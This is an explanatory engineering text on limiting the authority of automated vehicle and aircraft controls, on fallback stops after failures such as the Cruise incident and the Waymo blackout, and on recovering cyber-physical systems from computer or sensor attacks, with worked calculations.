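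Road vehicles can have limits on total movement too. The United Nations regulation allows emergency steering systems to swerve around an obstacle. Where a lane marking is missing, the system may intervene only once and may move the car no more than 0.75 m toward the unmarked side. A limit on acceleration would only delay the car's departure from its lane, since even 0.1 m/s² takes the car in the earlier example out of its lane after four seconds.

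To limit the total, a system must measure it reliably. An aircraft can measure the position of its stabiliser directly, but a lane-keeping system that misreads the road markings may not detect that the car is leaving the lane. The driver's reaction time remains important for such faults.

### The cost of too little authority

Boeing raised MCAS's original 0.6-degree limit because the system would have been too weak at low speeds. The FAA notes that the 737 MAX could not meet its requirements for control feel without MCAS or a comparable system. The redesign therefore had to leave MCAS enough authority to be effective while preventing that authority from accumulating.

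Comparing the sensors also makes MCAS unavailable whenever they disagree, even if one of them correctly shows a high angle of attack. The FAA could accept this because airliners do not normally fly in the conditions where MCAS matters. Tests also confirmed that the aircraft's basic behaviour in a stall met the requirements with MCAS off. For this function, doing nothing is usually safer than acting on a false reading.

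Limiting the sideways acceleration that an automatic steering function can command also limits how tight a bend the car can follow at a given speed. Following a bend of radius r at speed v requires a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 100 km/h, a limit of 3 m/s² allows a car to follow bends with a radius of 257 m or more, while a limit of 1 m/s² raises the minimum radius to 772 m. In a tighter bend, the car will run wide unless it slows down or the driver helps to steer.

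Switching the system off suddenly can be just as dangerous as a wrong command. If a car needs 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration to follow a bend and loses all steering support, it will drift out of its lane about as fast as if the system had wrongly steered at 3 m/s² on a straight road. UNECE therefore requires systems that reach their limits to keep helping as far as possible and to avoid a sudden loss of steering support. For lane-keeping systems in cars, Regulation 79 also requires the manufacturer's specified maximum lateral acceleration to be at least 0.8 m/s² between 100 and 130 km/h.

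Some in the industry have wanted automatic functions to have more authority. AVERE's *UN R79* (2019), a proposal by a European association for electric vehicles, would have raised the ceiling for cars from 3 to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 80 km/h. The change would have applied only above 4 °C and without heavy rain, when tyres can be expected to grip well. At 80 km/h, the higher ceiling would let a car follow a bend with a radius of 123 m instead of 165 m. But the car in the straight-road example would leave its lane after 0.65 s instead of 0.75 s.

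According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the UN working group was divided over AVERE's proposals. When AVERE presented a revised version in February 2021, the Netherlands objected that drivers might be confused about whether they or the system were in control. Regulation 171 came into force more than three years later with the ceiling still at 3 m/s².

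## What should a vehicle do when it cannot continue?

A driver-assistance system that reaches its limits can hand the car back to the driver. A car with nobody at the wheel needs a state in which it can wait for help. Stopping prevents a collision with a wall ahead, but on a motorway it makes the car an obstacle to the traffic behind. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 101 m to stop.

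### Machines that can stop and machines that cannot

Some fail-safe states are passive, meaning the machine can reach and stay in them without a working controller. When a lift loses power, for example, springs clamp its brakes. Components of such a machine can be fail-silent, which means they switch off after a fault instead of sending wrong commands. An aeroplane in flight has no passive safe state, so its flight controls must be fail-operational, which means they keep working after a fault, even if less well. This usually requires a second computer, power supply or actuator that the same fault cannot disable. Usage varies, and *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (2017) counts both kinds of behaviour as fail-safe.

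After a fault, a driverless car still needs a controller until it has parked. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 2.5 s with full braking and 10 s with gentle braking at 2 m/s². Driving on at 20 m/s to an exit 1 km away takes 50 s. The car's sensors, steering and brakes have to keep working that long despite the fault, so reaching a better but more distant stopping place requires more redundancy.

### The fallback condition

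FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car may need to reach this state after a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system or a departure from the conditions the system can handle. It does so through a minimal risk manoeuvre. The standard ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) distinguishes two basic types of manoeuvre, a stop in the traffic lane and a stop on the shoulder.

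The level of automation determines whether the system has to reach this fallback condition without a person's help. On the widely used scale from the engineering society SAE, a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over, while a level 4 system has to reach it by itself.

A minimal risk manoeuvre is not guaranteed to minimise risk. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a car cannot minimise risk without analysing its surroundings, and that simply stopping may leave an unacceptable risk.

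The manoeuvre can go badly wrong, as it did in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. According to Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate, the software mistook the collision for a side impact. The car then pulled over to clear the lane, dragging the woman about 6 m underneath it at up to 3.4 m/s.

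Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, because a car is in less danger at the kerb than in a lane. But the Cruise car had already stopped, and it started moving again based on a false estimate of its state. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

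### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo had 829 cars working in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

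They also worked for the first few hours of this one. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above the usual number. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

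Waymo emphasises that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The figure shows that they could usually handle such an intersection, but not how long they took. A car that blocked an intersection for ten minutes before receiving its confirmation would presumably still count as having crossed successfully. According to the filing, the cars also stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it can't be used to calculate how often the confirmation checks failed.

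*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stranded Waymo cars blocked public transport. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency thinks its records miss many incidents, because its staff had more urgent work than documenting them.

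Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A company can stop accepting passengers immediately, but its cars still have to cross the same dark intersections to return to their depots.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. The distinction matters less than it seems to. Waymo's filing describes cars programmed to wait until someone answers, and that rule is safe only if there are enough staff to answer soon.

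### Many cars, the same helpers

A simple model shows how abruptly such a system can fail. Suppose N cars each drive for T minutes between requests, and the remote workers can answer μ requests per minute. They can keep up as long as N/T is no more than μ. Beyond that point a queue forms, and it grows until so many cars are waiting that the others send only μ requests per minute. The number of cars still driving is then μT, the number waiting is N − μT, and each wait lasts

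N/μ − T minutes.

Waymo has not disclosed its staffing, so the numbers in this table are invented. They assume 800 cars and 20 answers per minute:

| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute with no queue | Cars waiting | Length of each wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 13 | almost none | seconds |
| 30 min | 27 | 200 | 10 min |
| 20 min | 40 | 400 | 20 min |
| 10 min | 80 | 600 | 30 min |

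On an ordinary day, the workers have a third of their capacity to spare. But a power cut makes every car ask for help more often at the same time, and if each car asks three times as often, half the fleet comes to a standstill. Hiring in proportion to the fleet would not shorten the wait, because the wait depends on the number of cars per worker. A larger fleet would still block more streets.

The model is also too optimistic, because it leaves out how the stopped cars affect one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. He also suspected that the industry's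 methods for sorting and assigning requests were poor enough to lengthen the delays.

He also hypothesized that the cars had lost contact with the remote workers altogether. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, but an earthquake could easily cause both a backlog and a loss of contact.

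In control terms, each car's state includes the length of the queue for a worker's help. A car that stops at an intersection will move on in seconds if a worker is free. If 400 other cars are ahead of it in the queue, it may block an ambulance, even though its position, speed and surroundings are the same. Engineers won't find this problem if they test the fallback on one car at a time.

Waymo's changes affect different terms of the model. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests, so T rises. An alert for sudden increases in requests lets the company act sooner, for example by removing cars, which lowers N. At a hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo apologised for the disruption and described a new system for prioritising problems. Its representatives would not say how many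 cars each remote worker supports or when the company would increase its capacity.

None of the changes in Waymo's filing limits how long a car may wait in a lane. The changes also reduce confirmation checks, so the cars more often decide on their own at intersections where Waymo once wanted those decisions checked. That may well be justified after 7,000 crossings, but it reduces one risk by adding another.

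The city asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with their fleets and to test them in exercises with local agencies. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the rulemaking to address. The city's request seems better supported, since the hotline had already failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times without an effective response.

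### A minimum standard for stopping

Smith has argued since before the power cut that the definition of the fallback condition needs a minimum standard. Under SAE's definition, the condition varies with the failure, the surroundings and the capabilities of the driving system. In a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith shows that this makes the definition circular. If the fallback condition is whatever state a system can reach, then every system that stops has reached it. A car that can only stop in its lane would qualify as level 4, and level 3 would no longer exist.

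He proposes to separate two ideas. The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach with everything that has gone wrong. The expected condition is the state it ought to reach given the road and the mechanical condition of the vehicle, but ignoring faults in the driving system itself. Three cases show the difference:

| What happens | Attainable | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
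| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys the sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

After hitting the deer, the car should still stop in its lane if it can do nothing better. But the driving system has then failed, and the company cannot call this a successful fallback. Under the second idea, the minimum standard is that a car should stop outside active traffic lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. A poorly designed system has to meet the same standard as a good one, so a company cannot lower the standard by leaving out a backup power supply.

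Smith concedes that the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. This difficulty does not arise for most of the San Francisco cars, which seem to have had no mechanical fault. Traffic may have blocked some of them, but a car that simply waited at an open intersection for a remote worker did not meet the minimum requirement. Smith writes that level 3 would arguably be the better classification for Waymo's cars if they pause in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

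### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the main requirements. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report on the vehicles' performance after release. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

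There are two versions, because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives those countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of those countries object. The parallel Global Technical Regulation has no direct force. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each participating country decides how much of it to put into national law.

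The rules on stopping are less definite than Smith would like. According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they specify when a vehicle must reach its fallback condition, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. Under the guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The examples given range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space.

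SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reads the rules as requiring systems to aim for a safe and legal place to stop. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the reporting duties, notes that the text does not define an unsafe stopping place, and that manufacturers do not have to report a vehicle that stops in one. Regulators could therefore miss failures like the one in San Francisco. A separate provision against unreasonable disruption of traffic may cover some of these cases. The drafters left remote assistance for later work.

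The rules call the fallback condition a "mitigated risk condition". In May 2026, the drafters replaced the remaining uses of "minimal risk manoeuvre" in the draft with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The summaries of their papers on GlobalAutoRegs don't include a reason for the change. An earlier UN working group had already worried about overstatement. GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020) notes that the group preferred "minimal" to "minimum" because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best available solution.

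"Mitigated" weakens the claim further, probably for a similar reason. A car that stops in a lane after losing its sensors is safer than one that keeps driving without them, but its risk is not minimal. The new term is more accurate, but it makes it easier to call a poor stopping place a success. Smith regrets that SAE may adopt it too.

### Stoppages since the power cut

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped, many of them on ring roads. It also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger who spent nearly two hours on an elevated road. According to the commentary, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their fallback of stopping where they were.

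The police gave only a system fault as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries. Baidu had still not published an explanation when its cars returned to some suburban districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the commentary is right, the connection was a single point of failure for the whole fleet, and adding remote workers would not have helped. A mandatory Chinese standard, which its drafters completed in June, would require a car to use its own systems to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote assistance.

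In November 2026, California's DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after one of its cars failed to recognise a police blockade on Interstate 280 (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*). Nobody was hurt. Waymo then halted freeway driving throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

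On 18 November, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and several Waymo cars got stuck and held up traffic. This time, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. Having fewer cars on the road reduces obstructions and requests for help, but a car already in deep water may be unable to reach a better stopping place.

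## How can a machine recover when its computer or sensors are attacked?

Unlike a power cut, an attack can target the weak point in a vehicle's design. In a Simplex system, an attacker who takes over the computer can disable the backup, and one who falsifies the sensor readings can cause the decision module to make wrong decisions. Defences against both kinds of attack rely on the time a physical machine takes to reach a dangerous state.

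### Inertia gives the defender time

A thief who copies a password has it immediately, but an attacker who takes over a car's computer still has to move the car. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s when the attacker opens the throttle and accelerates it at 4 m/s². After t seconds it has covered 20t + 2t² metres, and with brakes of 8 m/s² it needs another (20 + 4t)²/16 metres to stop. If it was d metres from the wall when the attack began, it is still recoverable as long as

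d ≥ 25 + 30t + 3t².

The attacker therefore needs 0.63 s to make the crash inevitable from 45 m, 2.1 s from 100 m and 4.1 s from 200 m. If the defenders regain control of the computer within that time, they can still stop the car. They don't have to notice the attack if they routinely retake control often enough.

### Forced restarts

Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, turned this idea into a design that restarts the whole computer again and again. Each cycle has five steps:

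1. A timer on a separate chip resets the computer, which loads its original software from read-only memory. This removes anything the attacker has added.
2. The computer keeps its network and debugging connections closed, so that nobody can break in again yet. Only the sensors and actuators remain connected.
3. The backup controller runs the machine while another program calculates when the next restart has to happen.
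4. The computer sends this time to the timer. The timer accepts one setting per restart and ignores any others.
5. The computer opens its connections, and the primary controller takes over until the timer resets the computer again.

During the fifth step, an attacker may control all the software but cannot stop the timer. The calculation in the third step assumes the worst case, in which the attacker takes over as soon as the connections open. It also includes the reboot time, because the actuators keep carrying out the last command they received while the computer is down. If the next restart comes after δ seconds and a reboot takes T seconds, the attacker's influence lasts for δ + T seconds.

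A value of δ is safe if no sequence of commands can cause harm within that time and the backup can still rescue the machine from every state the attacker could have put it in by then. The program tests different values by computing the states the machine could reach. If it finds no safe value, the machine is too close to danger to tolerate any attack, so the connections stay closed and the backup keeps control until the machine is far enough from danger.

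For the car, δ + T replaces t in the inequality above. Abdi and colleagues measured a reboot time of 0.39 s on their test computer. With that computer, the primary controller could drive for 1.7 s at a time from 100 m, but only 0.24 s from 45 m.

### A helicopter and a warehouse

The researchers applied the design to a two-rotor laboratory helicopter, which must not hit the surface beneath it, and to the heating and cooling of a simulated warehouse, whose temperature must stay between 20 and 30 °C.

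| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time until the next restart | 1.23 s | 6,235 s |
| Reboot time | 0.39 s | 10 s (assumed) |
| Share of time available to the primary controller | 64.3% | 99.9% |

The shares are averages weighted toward the states in which each machine usually operates. The warehouse can go up to an hour and three quarters without a restart, because even heaters at full power change its temperature slowly. The helicopter can become unsafe within seconds, so it needs frequent restarts, and each reboot takes up a large part of the cycle. Even in the helicopter's most favourable state, its primary controller could run for at most 1.23 s out of every 1.62 s, or 76% of the time, before counting the trusted interval after each reboot. Such short cycles also rule out longer tasks, such as connecting to a remote server and proving one's identity to it.

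Abdi and colleagues then tested attacks on the helicopter's computer. They shut down the primary controller, replaced sensor readings inside the software with false ones, and, as the worst case, turned off the rotors at the moment each trusted interval ended. The helicopter never hit the surface, but in the worst case it made no progress because it spent nearly all its time rebooting or recovering under the backup. The design protects the machine from damage, but an attacker who breaks in after every restart can still stop it from doing its job.

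A restart leaves the original vulnerability in place, so an attacker may find it easy to break in again. The researchers therefore randomised the order in which the computer creates and runs its tasks, which makes the same attack harder to repeat.

For machines that would need impractically frequent restarts, they suggest restarting at fixed intervals without the guarantee. This can help or do harm. Suppose each restart gives the attacker a fresh attempt, with probability p of causing damage before the next one. Over n intervals, the probability of damage is

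1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a restart every 20 s, there are 180 intervals in an hour. If the attacker has a 0.1% chance of causing damage in each interval, the probability of damage within the hour is 16%. If the chance is 5%, damage is almost certain, even if the attacker would have had only a 50% chance in an hour without restarts. Restarts at fixed intervals work well against attacks that take a long time to prepare, but they may only give the attacker more attempts if the attack either succeeds quickly or stalls.

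### Restarting less, and recovering faster

Restarting is still one of the main defences against a compromised controller. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilient machines, lists it alongside Simplex and a third design in which the backup receives the primary controller's inputs after a delay. The delay can give the system time to discard a malicious input before it reaches the backup.

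*Chameleon* (2026) tries to avoid taking the whole computer offline. It divides a vehicle's software into compartments and trains a machine-learning model to imitate each one. When a detector finds that an attacker has corrupted a compartment's memory, the system replaces that compartment with its model while the rest of the software keeps running. The evaluation used four simulated and three real vehicles. Unlike a forced restart, this approach depends on detecting the attack and identifying the corrupted compartment.

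*REPOSE* (2026) examines restarts of individual tasks. In a simulated control system attacked at 2 s, restarting the affected task brought the system back to a safe state by about 3.5 s. Cleaning up before the restart was the most secure option, but a restart alone kept the deviation tolerable.

When several subsystems depend on one another, the slowest to recover can endanger them all. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulates an attacker taking over every subsystem at once. One subsystem recovered too slowly, and the average temperature fell below the safe limit. When recovery times met the design's condition, the system stayed safe, but it then needed up to three seconds to regain enough margin to withstand another round of attacks.

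### False sensor readings

A restart does not help when the sensor readings are wrong, because clean software will still act on false data. Suppose the car's distance sensor reads 20 m too high. A Simplex filter that brakes at a measured distance of 25 m will start braking when the car is really 5 m from the wall, and the car will hit the wall at nearly 18 m/s.

Researchers have developed many ways to detect attacks on a machine's computer or sensors, usually by comparing sensor readings with a model's predictions. In 2020, Zhang, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations* that far fewer researchers had studied what the machine should do after the alarm. By then it may have been acting on false data for seconds, and its true state is unknown. Their method first estimates the machine's state and how much time it has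 to recover, then steers it to a set of target states.

In normal operation, the computer records the machine's physical states and commands. The records of earlier states are called checkpoints. A checkpoint is trusted only when it is older than the longest time an attack could go undetected. When a detector raises an alarm, it also estimates when the attack began, and the computer goes back to the last checkpoint before that time.

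From there it calculates forward, using the commands it has given since. If x is the state, u the command and v an unknown disturbance of limited size, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + vₜ,

where the matrices A and B describe how the machine responds. Because v is unknown, the result is a set of possible states, which usually grows with every step. Suppose the car's last trustworthy checkpoint put it 100 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the alarm comes 2 s later, and the car was told to hold its speed throughout. It should now be 60 m from the wall. If unknown influences can change its acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s², it could be as close as 59 m and travelling at 21 m/s.

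The computer then extends the calculation into the future, assuming the current command continues, until the first moment when harm is possible. This moment is the recovery deadline, which for the car is 2.7 s away. Finally, the computer looks for a sequence of commands that, from every possible starting state, keeps the machine safe and brings it into the target set before the deadline.

Zhang and colleagues' deadline is the time by which the recovery must be complete, whereas the available reaction time used for Auto GCAS measures how long a pilot can wait before starting to recover. The deadline can be too strict. If the disturbance also reduces braking to 7.5 m/s², the car needs 2.8 s to stop from 21 m/s, so the method would find no solution even though the car could stop with almost 30 m to spare. The researchers acknowledge that their method can miss recoveries that exist. Any recovery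 it does find is guaranteed to work as long as the estimated start of the attack is right, the recovery begins on time and the real machine stays within the model's error bound.

### How fast the recovery has to be

Zhang and colleagues simulated three kinds of sensor attack (altered, delayed and replayed readings) on five systems, including a turning car, an aircraft and a quadrotor. The method recovered the system in all fifteen cases. In the case with the shortest deadline, the car had to return to its target within three control steps of 0.02 s each, or 0.06 s in total. Calculating the recovery took between 0.7 and 11 ms, at most 55% of a control step.

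The first method's recoveries were safe but often jerky, because it accepted any sequence of commands that met the constraints. *Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) makes the path smoother by adding a penalty that grows with the square of each command and each deviation from the target. The new method also holds the machine in the target set for a while, so that someone can reset the sensors before the original controller takes over again. The calculation now takes up to 39 ms, nearly two control steps, so the computer predicts the machine's state at the end of the calculation and plans from there.

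In simulations of fifteen attacks, five led to an unsafe state when nothing intervened. An older method that rebuilt the state but kept the original controller missed the deadline in eight cases. An ordinary controller may correct errors too gently for an emergency, even when it has a good estimate of the state.

Both versions ignore all the sensors after an alarm, so errors accumulate throughout the recovery. With small disturbances, the simulated quadrotor could stay at its target height for 3.8 s after the deadline. When the disturbances were seven times as large, this fell to about 0.1 s, and at eight times the method found no recovery.

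### Keeping the sensors that still work

In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) showed on a real drone what can happen when a computer discards every sensor. They falsified readings from two of the drone's five types of sensor and used the smoother recovery method. During take-off, the drone climbed to 18 m instead of 10 m because the computer had no measurement of its height. In a second attack, during landing, the drone touched down 15 m from its destination.

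Their own system, DeLorean, first identifies which sensors are false. It learns from flights without attacks how much each quantity normally changes from one moment to the next, and sets a threshold at the median change plus three standard deviations. If a quantity's change exceeds its threshold in two successive comparisons, DeLorean treats the sensor that measures it as false. It rebuilds only the quantities measured by that sensor and takes the rest from the other sensors.

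A subtle attack on satellite positioning could go undetected for 15 to 18 s, so DeLorean records states in windows of 15 to 18.5 s and, after an alarm, uses only the previous window. A shorter window might contain false data, but with a longer one the computer would have to calculate forward from an older state.

The table gives the share of simulated missions that succeeded, meaning that the vehicle ended within 10 m of its destination without crashing or stalling:

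| Types of sensor attacked | Discarding all sensors | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% |

With one type of sensor under attack, DeLorean lengthened the mission by 2.4%, compared with 14.5% for the other method. DeLorean loses this advantage when all five types give false readings, because no correct measurements are left.

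On three real drones and a ground rover, 92.5% of missions succeeded and no vehicle crashed. The failed missions ended 15.6 m from the target on average. These are good results for a delivery over an open field, but the tests assumed no obstacles. A drone that ends up 9 m off course counts as a success, yet in a street it might hit a building. Dash and colleagues also imitated the attacks by altering sensor readings in software, because they lacked the equipment to interfere with the sensors physically.

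A recovery system can also activate when there is no attack. In 20 simulated missions per method, with moderate wind and no attack, DeLorean triggered an unnecessary recovery in one mission, while three other methods of diagnosing the sensors each did so in three or four. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a second, independent check can prevent many of the unnecessary recoveries that a detector would otherwise trigger.

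### When nobody knows which sensors are false

*Real-Time Data-Predictive Attack-Recovery for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) extends the earlier method to machines that a single linear model describes poorly. The new version updates the model during recovery, keeps using intact sensors, and checks each plan before carrying it out. If a plan fails the check, a separate fail-safe method takes over.

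A machine can keep updating its diagnosis of an attack. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) keeps a running probability that each sensor is under attack and disables suspect sensors. When a sensor's status is too uncertain, it runs a test to find out more. *ARMOR* (2025) instead trains a drone's controller to cope with false data. During training, one network receives full information about each simulated attack, and a second learns to do without it, using only the drone's recent sensor data.

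Diagnosis cannot always show which sensors are false. If three sensors put the wall at 45, 45 and 65 m and at most one is false, the distance must be 45 m. If there are only two sensors, and they read 45 and 65 m, either could be right. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) explains the general condition for linear systems. If up to s sensors may be false, the data fit only one state as long as any 2s sensors could be removed and the rest would still determine the state. Otherwise several states may fit the data, and a cautious controller has to choose a command that is safe for all of them. In the two-sensor example, the car would have to brake as if the wall were 45 m away. Liu (2025) is more optimistic, arguing in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* that an attacker would find it very hard to stop his two methods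 from reconstructing the state.

### What must stay beyond the attacker's reach

Each of these defences protects one part of the machine by trusting another:

| Defence | What the attacker may control | What must stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Forced restarts | All running software once the connections are open | The stored software, the timer, and the physical sensors and actuators |
| Zhang and colleagues' recovery | Any or all sensor readings | The detector, the checkpoints, the recovery software and the actuators |
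| DeLorean | Any or all sensor readings | The software, the communication links and the area where the mission starts |

The first row is harder to achieve than it looks. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026), an analysis of satellite flight software, warns that a restart may bring back compromised code or data if the system does not verify what it reloads.

Forced restarts work only if the sensors are sound, while recovery from false readings depends on sound software, so an attacker who compromises both could defeat either defence used alone. Combining the two is difficult because recovery from false readings needs checkpoints from before the attack, and a restart that clears the memory would erase them. If the computer keeps the checkpoints somewhere that survives the restart, an attacker might be able to alter them. They would need their own protected storage, which cannot be read-only because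 it must constantly accept new data.

These methods also don't help if the attacker controls the actuators. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) studies this case for systems that move between a limited number of distinct states. It looks for a path from every state in which the system detects an attack to a region where attackers can no longer interfere. No step on that path may expose the system to a further attack. Such a path does not always exist. A car has none, for example, if the attacker controls its only brakes.

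## When do the guarantees fail?

A machine can be lost even when nobody attacks it and its safety proof contains no mistake. The proof describes a model, which may not match the machine. The sensors may report the wrong state. The engineers may have left a hazard out of the constraints, or parts that each work as designed may cause harm together. Extra margin helps against errors in the model and the sensors, but much less against hazards nobody thought of, so safety engineers also need methods for finding them.

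### A wrong model

On a wet road that halves its braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it cannot avoid hitting the wall 45 m away. A Simplex filter still set for 8 m/s² waits another second and brakes at 25 m, and the car hits the wall at 14 m/s. Braking at 45 m would have reduced the impact speed to 6 m/s.

A barrier filter that uses the function h = d − v²/(2b) has the same problem. With b set to 8, h still falls by v/2 per second under the strongest braking the wet road allows. At the edge of the set h must not fall, so no available command meets the condition. Kim (2026, *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*) calls such a function a candidate rather than a valid barrier function, because validity depends on how the machine moves and what its actuators can deliver. Kim also warns that some published demonstrations use machines whose dynamics already make them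 safe, such as simulated robots that can change speed instantly. A car that could do this could stop anywhere, so testing it would never expose a wrong value of b.

Filters can still work when the model's errors are smaller. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tests a filter trained for a friction of 1.0 on more slippery surfaces, using 16 obstacle layouts. At a friction of 0.85, the planner alone was unsafe on three layouts and the filtered system on none. At 0.70, the planner alone was unsafe on seven and the filtered system on one. The filter could relax its learned constraint slightly when the model was inaccurate, and it did so six to nine times as often on the slippery surfaces as at the friction it was trained for. With only 16 layouts, the difference at 0.70 could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and losing 30% of the grip is milder than losing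 half.

### What a margin for error costs

The safest response is to plan for the worst case. Hobbs and colleagues suggest replacing the single model with one that includes a range of possible deviations. If b may be anything from 4 to 8 m/s², the car must keep d ≥ v²/8, which is safe on both roads, but it then has to drive on a dry day as if the road were wet.

Engineers can accept a small probability of failure instead. Suppose tests show that the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² in 99% of stops. Planning with 6 m/s² allows a higher speed, but supporting the 99% figure with 95% confidence takes about 300 test stops with none falling short. The figure is also an average over the roads in the tests, so on a rainy day most stops may fall below 6 m/s².

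A third option is to update the margin from data as the machine runs. The table compares the options for a car 45 m from the wall:

| Braking the filter assumes | Highest speed allowed | Where the guarantee fails |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (dry road) | 26.8 m/s | On any wetter road |
| 6 m/s² (reached in 99% of stops) | 23.2 m/s | In 1% of stops overall, but more in rain |
| 4 m/s² (worst case) | 19.0 m/s | On roads worse than the assumed worst, such as ice |
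| Latest estimate from data | Varies | When the road has changed since the last measurement |

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) shows how a margin enters a barrier filter that works in steps. If x is the state, u the command and f̂(x, u) the next state the model predicts, the filter requires

h(f̂(x, u)) − c ≥ (1 − γ)h(x),

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast h may fall and c is the margin for model error. As long as the model never overestimates the next value of h by more than c, the real machine meets the original condition too. For the wet-road car with steps of 0.1 s, full braking at 20 m/s leaves h about 1 m lower than the model predicts, so c must be about 1 m.

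E-values measure the evidence that a given c is large enough. Unlike ordinary significance tests, they stay valid however often the engineer looks at the results, so the check can run after every new measurement.

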